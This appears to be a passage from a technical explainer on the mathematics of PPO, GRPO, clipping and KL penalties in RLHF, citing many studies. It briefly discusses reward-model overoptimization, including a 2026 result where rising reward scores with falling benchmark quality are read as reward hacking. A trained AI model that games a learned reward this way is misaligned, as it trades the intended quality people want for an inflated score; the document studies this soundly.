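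*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size. It studies rewards of 0 or 1, whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) if the policy succeeds with probability p. Dividing by it doubles the gradient at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by about ten at p = 0.99. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, this helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) points out that when a prompt's rewards barely vary, dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the noise in the gradient.

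PPO implementations usually rescale advantages across a whole minibatch, which mixes many prompts. This maintains their overall size, but a prompt whose responses all score about the same still contributes little, because the other prompts determine the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues explain that the Adam optimizer doesn't fix this because it normalizes the gradient of the batch as a whole, and they saw the problem in experiments that used Adam. Prompts where some sampled responses score well above others therefore still influence the update most.

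### Gradients shrink as the policy grows confident

The natural gradient overstates how quickly an ordinary optimizer reaches near-certainty. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze plain gradient steps, which change a response's logit in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − the policy's average score).

When the policy almost always gives the best response, the bracket is close to zero for that response because its score nearly equals the average, and π(y) is close to zero for every other response. With two responses whose scores differ by g, the log-odds grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p)g, compared with g under the natural gradient. The table shows these rates for g = 1. The last column gives the rate when the advantages are divided by the prompt's own standard deviation, as in GRPO.

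| Probability of the better response | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Plain gradient, rescaled advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

Mei and colleagues proved that under plain gradient steps, the gap between the average score and the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster. With two responses, the log-odds grow without limit, but each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows the same self-limiting effect for single samples. At equal advantage, an action with a probability of 10% gets a logit change nine times as large as one with a probability of 90%.

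PPO with Adam probably lies between the natural and plain gradients. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so if all the gradients shrink together, the steps shrink much less. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) lists Adam among the methods that keep changes to the policy more even in size. Razin and colleagues also doubt that near-certainty is a common obstacle in language models, whose distributions over responses are rarely close to deterministic.

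The slowdown depends on the policy's confidence, not its score. If a policy averages 12 points but still writes varied answers, some scoring well above others, its updates are as strong as they were at 2 points.

### Turner and Einhorn's argument

In a 2023 blog post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn argued that this unlimited push is a flaw in the advantage formula. Their example is a policy that completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The policy starts with a 50% probability of choosing each word. The value estimate starts at 0 and, with a learning rate of 1, equals the most recent reward after each update. Each update also adds the advantage directly to the logit of the chosen word.

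| Episode | Word | Value estimate before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

From then on, every switch from one word to the other adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "wedding". The rewards never change, but they can keep producing updates to the policy without limit. Turner and Einhorn wanted a given reward to produce a limited change.

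Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error, subtracts a separate estimate for the word the policy chose. The first time each word is chosen, "wedding" gets an advantage of +1 and "party" gets +0.5. After that, both estimates are correct, every advantage is 0, and the policy stays at 62% "wedding". That is also the share of people who would prefer "wedding" if the half-point gap came from a Bradley–Terry reward model.

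The method effectively stops the exponential tilt at ηt = 1, and a KL penalty with β = 1 has the same optimum. But it wouldn't neutralize an absurdly high score. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores ten points more, the policy still ends up about 22,000 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

Einhorn tested the idea on a tiny transformer, with three layers and two possible tokens, that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The alternative didn't collapse onto a single strategy, but its results varied across trials and depended on details such as whether the code whitened the advantages. Over long runs, its policy seemed to drift toward choosing at random, which Turner and Einhorn admitted would be disappointing if it held in general. They also planned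 to compare the methods on text adventure games, but the language models couldn't learn to play. In a footnote, Turner reports being less convinced than before that RLHF causes mode collapse in language models, but still stands by the theoretical analysis.

One reader replied that the advantage formula is correct and that the example fails because the fixed learning rate makes the value estimate oscillate. The reader also blamed poor exploration, meaning that the policy updates greedily on whatever it has tried so far. Turner answered that the alternative converges even with a fixed learning rate.

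Oscillation isn't the underlying cause of the collapse, and correcting it wouldn't stop the policy from moving toward certainty. Even if the value estimate always equaled the policy's true average reward, "wedding" would still have a positive advantage at any probability below 100%. Better exploration would help the policy find the best response, but that response's log-odds would then grow without limit.

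Near-certainty is reasonable when the reward is reliable and the gap between options is large. In other replies, people gave the examples of choosing ice cream over a slap in the face, or saving a life over committing murder, where a policy should pick the better option practically every time. The case for near-certainty is much weaker when two responses differ by half a point in a learned score, because the reward model then predicts that 38% of people would prefer the lower-scored response.

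### Extreme probabilities and extreme scores

Turner and Einhorn's argument is about extreme probabilities, where a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, rather than extreme reward scores. Either can occur without the other.

A policy's probabilities can become extreme while its score stays ordinary. Jordan and colleagues trained policies in a simple two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 point and a distant goal worth 10. When the step size was too large, policies often became nearly deterministic before they learned to reach the distant goal, and then stayed stuck for a long time. This happened with both PPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method from 1992. Scores also can't become extreme when a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the log-odds of a correct answer can still grow without limit.

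In the Gaussian tilt, by contrast, the policy's scores are as spread out after 1,000 steps as at the start, even though their average is 10 standard deviations higher (see the earlier table). Liu shows that diversity, measured by entropy, can even rise at first in a tilt if the high-scoring strategies started out rare.

Diversity can also disappear without any difference in score. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under plain gradient steps, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities, p₁ and p₂, changes at the rate

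p₁·A₁ − p₂·A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are their advantages. Suppose two equally good outcomes, each worth 1 point, have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad outcome worth 0 has the remaining 20%. The average is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. But the rate is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the more common one pulls ahead. As its lead grows, so does its share of the updates.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that the log-ratio grows in proportion to the difference in reward, whatever the optimization algorithm. That rule describes the natural gradient, under which two equally good outcomes keep their original ratio. The theorem covers plain gradient steps and predicts no drift if all outcomes have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

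Sinha and colleagues tested a correction that divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples. On three sets of puzzles with several valid answers each, a 4-billion-parameter model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers when trained with ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% when trained with the correction. The method doesn't carry over directly to PPO with a learned critic.

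Small samples add to the problem. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) shows that with unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the ideal update never makes any kind of correct answer less likely. A real batch contains only some of the kinds of correct answer. Once the policy is confident in those, raising their probability takes probability from the correct kinds that the batch missed. Rescaling the advantages slows this down but doesn't remove the cause.

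For the score to become extreme, the reward model must also give very high scores to some responses, and the policy must be able to learn to produce those responses during training. Such scores are possible because nothing caps the reward model's output.

PPO can drive reward scores to extreme values gradually. If scores follow a normal curve and the policy doesn't change, a run of 2 million episodes, the length Ziegler and colleagues used, would probably not include any response more than 5 standard deviations above the starting mean. But once training has raised the mean by 3 standard deviations, with the same spread, about one response in 44 scores that high. PPO can then make these responses more common, and the next batch will contain responses that score even higher.

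PPO can work its way up to a high-scoring response only if there are intermediate responses whose scores rise along the way. If a nonsensical response scores 20 but everything resembling it scores badly, PPO is unlikely ever to sample it. Razin and colleagues found that in three of seven text-generation datasets, the pretrained model's responses to many prompts all had nearly the same poor score, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Supervised fine-tuning helped by making better responses likely enough to sample. For some datasets, fine-tuning on just 1% of the examples allowed reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. Fine-tuning could also make some overrated responses likely enough to sample.

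### What is specific to PPO

Little of this upward drive is specific to PPO. REINFORCE and GRPO maximize the same average reward, so without a penalty they have the same optimum at infinite log-odds. The critic, baseline and clipping affect how quickly and how noisily the reward climbs. *REINFORCE++* (2025), for example, keeps PPO's clipped objective but removes the critic and rescales the advantages over a large batch. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that even direct methods such as DPO can overoptimize.

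Best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, raises the score very efficiently for a given KL divergence. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 60,000 responses would average about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean at a KL divergence of 10 nats, where Mroueh's upper bound is 4.5. In practice, PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, which suggests that much of the change it makes to the model does nothing to raise the score.

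In the idealized training run, each additional standard deviation of reward takes the same number of steps as the last, because every batch comes from the improved policy. Best-of-n always draws from the original model, so each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of draws needed by a larger factor than the last. To average 10 standard deviations above the mean, it would need roughly 10²³ draws for every answer.

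## What clipping limits and what it leaves free

PPO samples each batch from the most recently updated policy, and clipping measures change from that policy. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can eventually get from the reference policy.

### The gradient of the clipped objective

For a single token, the gradient of the clipped objective is

∇L_t = m_t · A_t · ρ_t · ∇log π(y_t | s_t).

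As before, A_t is the advantage and ρ_t is the probability ratio between the current policy and the old policy. The factor m_t is a switch that equals 1 or 0. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through the cases:

| Ratio | Switch if the advantage is positive | Switch if the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 + ε | 0 | 1 |
| From 1 − ε to 1 + ε | 1 | 1 |
| Below 1 − ε | 1 | 0 |

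Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the ratio has left the allowed range in the direction the advantage favors. Apart from the advantage, the formula depends only on the current and old policies. The reference policy can therefore affect the gradient only through the advantage, if the program has subtracted a KL penalty from the token rewards. If the penalty's coefficient β is 0, the reference policy has no effect on the gradient.

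PPO code often clips other quantities too, so "clipping" can be ambiguous. Value-loss clipping discourages the value network from moving a prediction far from its earlier value. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a set limit. Colletti and Holzinger use both, with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Reward clipping caps the reward score itself, which the other two don't do.

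### Compounding over rounds

At the end of each round, the current policy becomes the old policy, so every ratio returns to 1 and the range from 0.8 to 1.2 applies to the new probabilities. If a token starts with a probability of 0.0001, has a positive advantage in every round, and rises to the clipping limit each time, its probability is 0.00012 after one round and 0.000144 after two.

| Rounds | Probability | Ratio to the old policy | Ratio to the reference policy | Log-ratio to the reference policy (nats) |
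|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 1.2 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 237 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1,470 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 9,100 | 9.1 |

After 50 rounds, a token that the reference policy chooses once in 10,000 times has become the usual choice. The summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues had about 3,900 rounds, so 50 rounds would be little more than 1% of a run. A token whose probability is multiplied by 0.8 each round falls from 0.9 to below 0.0001 in 41 rounds.

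Real token probabilities usually change more slowly, because learning rates are small and a token with a probability of 0.0001 rarely appears in a batch, which gives PPO few chances to reinforce it. But the clip doesn't tighten as the token gets further from its starting probability. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 would subtract about 0.09 points from the reward each time the token appeared after round 10, and about 0.46 points after round 50.

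Adding up the limits on single updates also understates how far the policy can move. Colletti and Holzinger convert a clip range of ε = 0.2 into a KL divergence of about ε²/2, or 0.02 nats, from the old policy. In the Gaussian tilt described earlier, 100 updates of 0.02 nats each would raise the mean score by 20 standard deviations and put the policy 200 nats from the reference policy. The total is 200 nats rather than the sum of 2 because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

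### Limits within a round

Every ratio starts a round at 1, so the clip can't act on the first gradient step, and it never acts if training takes only one step per batch. The program checks the ratio before each step, so only the learning rate and gradient clipping limit the size of the first one. The clip may stay inactive even over many steps. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a toy problem with eight steps per episode, clipping was inactive with 16 updates per batch and active with 64.

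Modern training systems complicate this because they often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Rounding and other small differences can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. If the ratio's denominator comes from the program that generated the response, the ratio isn't exactly 1 at the first step, and clipping can take effect immediately. Many open-source implementations instead recompute the old probabilities with the training program, which resets the starting ratio to 1, so the ratio no longer reflects the mismatch.

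Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the difference on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Their method, described below, came close when it measured change from the probabilities computed by the program that wrote the responses. When they switched it to recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

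Later steps can push a token's ratio past the limit. Clipping removes the token's own gradient, but all tokens share the network's parameters, so updates for other tokens keep changing its ratio. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) shows this with a tiny network that represents each of two situations by a single number. The same action has a positive advantage in both situations. If the two numbers have the same sign, every update for one situation also raises the action's probability in the other. Once the action's ratio passes the limit in one situation, its own gradient there stops, but updates from the other situation keep raising its probability.

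In experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, ratios strayed furthest when the network's internal features had degenerated until they barely distinguished one situation from another. Gradients from different situations then point in nearly the same direction, so clipping each situation separately has little effect. Performance collapsed in three of six games and three of four robot tasks. The collapse may not carry over to language models, which are larger and have normalization layers that these networks lacked, but both kinds of network share parameters across situations.

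Nothing in the clipped objective brings such a ratio back, because the token's own gradient is zero whether the ratio is 1.21 or 12.

Clipping alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. To prove convergence, Su and colleagues have to assume a separate limit on the average KL divergence from the old policy, which a program could enforce by ending a round early. Their upper bound on the error due to clipping is proportional to this KL limit times (1 + 1/ε)². With the KL limit fixed, reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the second factor from 36 to 121, because a narrower range discards more of the gradient. A smaller ε is therefore not automatically safer, although the actual error may be well below the bound.

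### Tokens and whole responses

The reward model scores whole responses, while the clip applies to each token separately. A response's probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.2, none has crossed the limit, yet the response has become 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times as likely in a single round. This is only possible if the old policy gave the response a probability below 1 in 83 million, but most 100-token answers meet that condition because it only requires a typical token probability below 83%.

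The ratios in a real response vary, and some fall below 1. But with GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, so the objective pushes all their probabilities in the same direction.

Qi and colleagues derive what a token-by-token objective leaves out. The exact change in average reward is the average, over the old policy's responses, of

r(x, y) · (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T − 1).

Before clipping, PPO's objective in effect replaces the product with a sum:

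r(x, y) · [(ρ_1 − 1) + (ρ_2 − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1)].

For three tokens with ratios of 1.2, the product of the ratios is 0.728 above 1. Adding up each ratio's deviation from 1 gives 0.6, a fair approximation. For 100 such tokens, the product is about 83 million and the sum is 20.

The approximation is safe only if the policy changes very little. To measure the change, Qi and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. It equals the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. They prove that the real improvement is at least the sum-based estimate minus

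2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²,

where T is the maximum length, ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance in any context. With 1,000 tokens, a reward of at most 1, and no more than 1% of the probability moved in any context, the formula subtracts about 200, so it guarantees nothing. A second bound in the paper grows more slowly with length. Both get weaker in proportion to ξ, which can be very large if nothing caps the reward model's output.

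### The ratio as a measure of change

Total variation distance also equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO compares |ρ − 1| with ε only for the one token it sampled, so Qi and colleagues describe clipping as a noisy, single-sample estimate of this distance.

Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the other tokens share the difference in proportion to their old probabilities. The total variation distance is 0.19. On average, 99 samples out of 100 are the common token, whose ratio of 0.81 is inside the clip range, so the clip does nothing. The other sample is a rare token with a ratio of 20. So |ρ − 1| is 0.19 for the common token and 19 for a rare one. Its average is 0.38, twice the total variation distance, as expected, but no single sample is close to that average.

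Clipping therefore allows common tokens larger absolute changes in probability than rare ones. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, even though only about 1% of the total probability has moved. With ε = 0.2, clipping would have removed the token's gradient once its probability passed 0.00012.

Low-probability tokens matter because models sample many of them. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens affected by clipping mostly had probabilities below 0.15. In mathematics training, these tokens included many numbers and symbols, along with words such as "Wait" and "Since" that often start a new step of reasoning.

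Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, connect this to the loss of variety during training. In the first 50 steps of their run with ordinary clipping, up to 60% of all clipping occurred at the upper limit on tokens with a probability below 0.2. The policy's entropy fell sharply over the same period and ended near 0.02, compared with 0.2 under their replacement for ordinary clipping.

Researchers disagree about which clipping limit harms training. Li and colleagues blame the upper limit, which stops rare but useful tokens from becoming more common. Qi and colleagues got the best results when they removed both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the policy's outputs later became less varied and performance dropped.

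### Replacements from 2026

Three of the proposed replacements make the limit depend on a token's old probability, p.

Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's one-sided switch but turns off a gradient when the policy has moved too far in total variation or KL divergence, regardless of the ratio. Calculating the full divergence over a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

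BandPO, a method from Li and colleagues, sets each token's clipping limits to the highest and lowest ratios that the token could have under any policy within a fixed divergence of the old one.

*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximation in which a token's contribution to KL divergence is proportional to p(ρ − 1)². Allowing each token the same contribution replaces the fixed clip range ε with √(δ/p), where δ sets the overall size.

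The table applies these rules to two tokens and repeats the compounding calculation. It also includes Clip-Higher, a common variant of ordinary clipping that raises only the upper limit, usually to 1.28. For BandPO, the table uses KL divergence from the old policy to the new one.

| Rule | Highest probability in one round, from 0.01 | Highest probability in one round, from 0.80 | Rounds from 0.0001 to 0.9 |
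|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 50 |
| Clip-Higher, upper limit 1.28 | 0.013 | no limit | 37 |
| Qi and colleagues, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Li and colleagues, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.905 | 8 |
| Cai and colleagues, δ = 0.05 | 0.032 | no limit | 11 |

All three replacements let a rare token become common far sooner than the ordinary clip does. That helps when the token is a useful step in a proof, but it also lets a phrase that the reward model overrates become common sooner.

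The replacements beat ordinary clipping on benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GMPO is a variant of GRPO that clips a geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Proposal | Test | Baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three contest sets, 3-billion-parameter Qwen | GRPO 17.6, Clip-Higher 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Three contest sets, 8-billion-parameter Llama | GRPO 44.1, Clip-Higher 46.6 | 47.4 |
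| Cai and colleagues | Seven contest sets, 8-billion-parameter Qwen | GRPO 28.5, Clip-Higher 30.6, GMPO 35.3 | 38.5 |
| Cai and colleagues | GSM8K, 7-billion-parameter Qwen, PPO with a critic | Ordinary clip 91.7, Clip-Higher 90.8 | 93.5 |

In five mathematics setups, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher. It also outperformed CISPO, which caps the ratio used as a weight but keeps every token's gradient.

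It is not fully clear what causes these gains. Cai and colleagues argue that their rule restricts common tokens more than ordinary clipping does, and they illustrate this with δ = 0.02. But in their main experiments they use δ = 0.05, which gives a wider range than ε = 0.2 at every probability, so some of the improvement may come from looser clipping overall. Li and colleagues do have evidence that tight limits on common tokens help. When they loosened those limits to match Clip-Higher, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points for all four models they tested.

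Yao and colleagues address the missing pull back toward the old policy. Their method keeps DPPO's boundary but replaces the switch with a weight that changes smoothly. When an update would move a token's probability further from its old value, the weight is

1 − |π − π_old| / δ.

With δ = 0.2, a token whose probability has moved by 0.1 gets half its usual gradient. At 0.2 the gradient is zero, and at 0.3 it reverses at half strength and pulls the probability back. (The paper lists a threshold of 12.5 for its experiments. If that were δ in this formula, the weight could never turn negative, so the number is presumably on another scale.)

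In six training setups, the method matched or beat the best of the alternatives, which included DPPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher. A version that applied the smooth weight only beyond the boundary did about as well as the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the weight's pull back toward the boundary.

Colletti and Holzinger reinterpret clipping rather than propose a new limit. They show that PPO's clipped gradient is identical to that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies by sample. The coefficient is 0 where clipping leaves the sample's gradient intact and −ρ_t·A_t where clipping removes it. Because the gradients are identical, the two versions had the same final returns on five simulated robotics tasks and two simpler control problems.

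The identity unifies clipping and KL penalties less than it seems to, because its coefficient is just the value that cancels the token's gradient. This coefficient is negative when the advantage is positive, while an ordinary KL penalty has a positive coefficient. The identity also measures divergence from the old policy, so it doesn't make clipping equivalent to a KL penalty from the reference policy.

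### Slower drift and early stopping

Clipping helps keep one batch from wrecking the policy, in language models as well as in the robotics tests of the original PPO paper. In the test on solvable mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues found that methods with no limit on the update eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. They traced the problem to no more than 0.5% of updates, in which a negative advantage cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilized training. Yao and colleagues found that training without a limit sometimes worked well, but performance dropped in three of their six setups, including one where accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

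Clipping can also do better than a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy that uses the same coefficient for every sample. On a simulated four-legged robot, Colletti and Holzinger measured an average return of 2,193 with clipping, 16 with a fixed-coefficient penalty and 159 with an adaptive one. Clipping also did better on a humanoid robot, but on the other tasks the differences were small and the penalty often did better.

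For RLHF, the slower drift leaves time to intervene. As long as ratios stay within the limit, a token's probability can grow by at most a factor of 6.2 in ten rounds, so someone who reads samples every ten rounds has a good chance of noticing a new behavior while it is still uncommon. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's built-in restraint slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting model, and they saw less overoptimization with it than with an explicit KL penalty.

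Stopping training in time requires a measure other than the reward score. Most of the 2026 experiments can't show this because they train on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qi and colleagues also ran DPPO with a learned reward model, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between steps 150 and 450, the average reward score rose from 51.3 to 70.3 with DPPO and from 36.7 to 45.2 with GRPO.

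They then used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 59.4% before training. At step 150 it was 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. Later checkpoints had higher reward scores but did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they reported the results from step 150.

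## What the KL penalty limits, and when it fails

The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, the model it started from, while clipping only slows its drift. The penalty grows with the policy's total divergence from the reference, so at some distance any further gain in score is smaller than the added penalty. That distance depends on the coefficient β and on how often the reference policy produces very high scores.

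### The penalized optimum

With the penalty, the quantity that PPO tries to maximize for a prompt x is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence is itself an average over those responses, so both terms fit under one average:

J(π) = −β × average of log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Its sum is Z, the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

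π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this proof and states that Z must be finite.

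The log-odds between two responses now have a finite limit:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

Suppose the two responses from earlier, with scores of 3.0 and 3.1, start out equally likely. Without a penalty, the log-odds of the higher-scoring one grow forever. With β = 0.1 they stop at 1, a probability of 73%, and with β = 0.05 they stop at 2, or 88%.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, and a step in that proof explains why training can come to rest. At the optimum, the penalized reward

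r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

is the same for every response. In the example with β = 0.1, the better response earns 3.1 minus a charge of 0.038, and the other earns 3.0 plus a bonus of 0.062. Both come to 3.062. Once the value network predicts that number, every advantage is zero.

A language model chooses tokens one at a time, so the optimum also has a token-level form. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write it as

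log [π*(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t)] = [Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)] / β.

Here Q is the expected penalized reward after the policy chooses that token, and V is the value of the state before the choice, defined so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.05, a token whose Q is 0.1 points above V becomes 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

Brown and colleagues consider PPO's handling of the KL penalty ad hoc, because PPO mixes the penalty into the rewards and doesn't use this formula. Their algorithm trains the policy and value function together so that the formula always holds. On summarization and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model, it reached about the same penalized reward as PPO, and a language model used as a judge picked its answers more often.

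### How far a small β lets the policy go

The optimum π* is an exponential tilt with 1/β in place of ηt, so in the idealized run without a penalty, the policy passes through it on the way to higher scores. If the reference policy's scores for a prompt follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the earlier formulas become

gain in mean score = σ²/β and KL = σ²/(2β²).

The table uses σ = 1.

| β | Gain in mean score (standard deviations) | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
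|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 556 |

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence. A β of 0.1 is an ordinary setting. Ziegler and colleagues, who rescaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1, used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, the penalty therefore allows extreme scores even if the optimizer works perfectly.

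The table probably overstates the drift in their case, because a variance of 1 over the whole dataset includes differences between prompts. If the standard deviation within a prompt is 0.5, β = 0.1 allows a reward gain of 5 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 12.5 nats.

The lower rows have a bigger problem. A normal curve can fit the sampled scores, but 30,000 samples typically reach only about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Under that curve, only one response in 10²³ scores above 10. Nobody can draw enough samples to check the curve that far out, so the fit provides almost no evidence about the region where the optimum for β = 0.1 would lie.

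The real tail of the score distribution may end early. The Reddit summaries had at most 75 tokens, and 556 nats over 75 tokens is 7.4 nats per token, so the typical token would have to be about 1,600 times as likely as under the reference policy. There may be no text with scores high enough to justify that.

The tail may also be fatter than the curve. Suppose that beyond some point, each additional standard deviation makes a score e times (about 2.7 times) rarer. With β = 0.1, the weight exp(r/β) grows by a factor of e¹⁰ over the same step, so the reweighted probabilities rise with the score instead of falling. Z would be infinite, and no optimum would exist. A real model has a finite number of responses up to a given length, so Z stays finite, but the optimal policy would concentrate on the few responses with the highest scores.

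### PPO compared with the optimum

Ziegler and colleagues checked how close PPO comes to the optimal policy π*. They needed a reward they could compute exactly, so they replaced human judgment with the log-odds that a text was positive, as given by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. To estimate the optimum, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(r/β).

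After 2 million episodes, the length of the main runs, PPO's policies scored significantly lower than the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence. More training largely closed the gap. The formula thus seems to describe what PPO approaches with more training, but a run of normal length can stop well short of it. For a small β, the length of the run may limit the score before the penalty does. The gap also means that some of the divergence in the shorter runs did not raise the score.

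This test covers only moderate divergences, because estimating the optimum by reweighting takes roughly e^KL samples, which is 22,000 at 10 nats and 5 × 10²¹ at 50 nats. PPO's reward kept rising at larger divergences, where the optimum would have taken too many samples to estimate, so there was no estimate to compare it with.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Since maximizing J means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), training with the penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the closest distribution among those that are practical to work with.

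In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The weight exp(r) is then that probability, and π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

With a Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores haven't been rescaled, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the predicted odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by these preference odds 1/β times: once at β = 1, and 20 times at β = 0.05, as if there were 20 independent pieces of equally strong evidence. Suppose the reward model predicts that 60% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally common under the reference policy. The preference odds are 1.5 to 1, and 1.5²⁰ is about 3,300, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy gives the preferred response about 3,300 times as often as the other. Any error in the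 predicted reward difference is also multiplied by 20, because all 20 factors come from the same estimate.

In the Bayesian view, training can fail because the target policy π* is wrong or because the trained policy doesn't reach it. Errors in the reward model make π* wrong, and a better optimizer then only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, because methods that minimize a divergence without maximizing any reward also work well. They admit that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain why, in practice, the reward score rises roughly in proportion to √KL.

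*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the exact result probably doesn't hold for implicit limits on divergence, such as early stopping or PPO's restraint on each step. In the idealized run with natural gradients, stopping when ηt = 1/β would give exactly π*. An ordinary optimizer follows a different path and can stop at the same KL divergence with a different policy.

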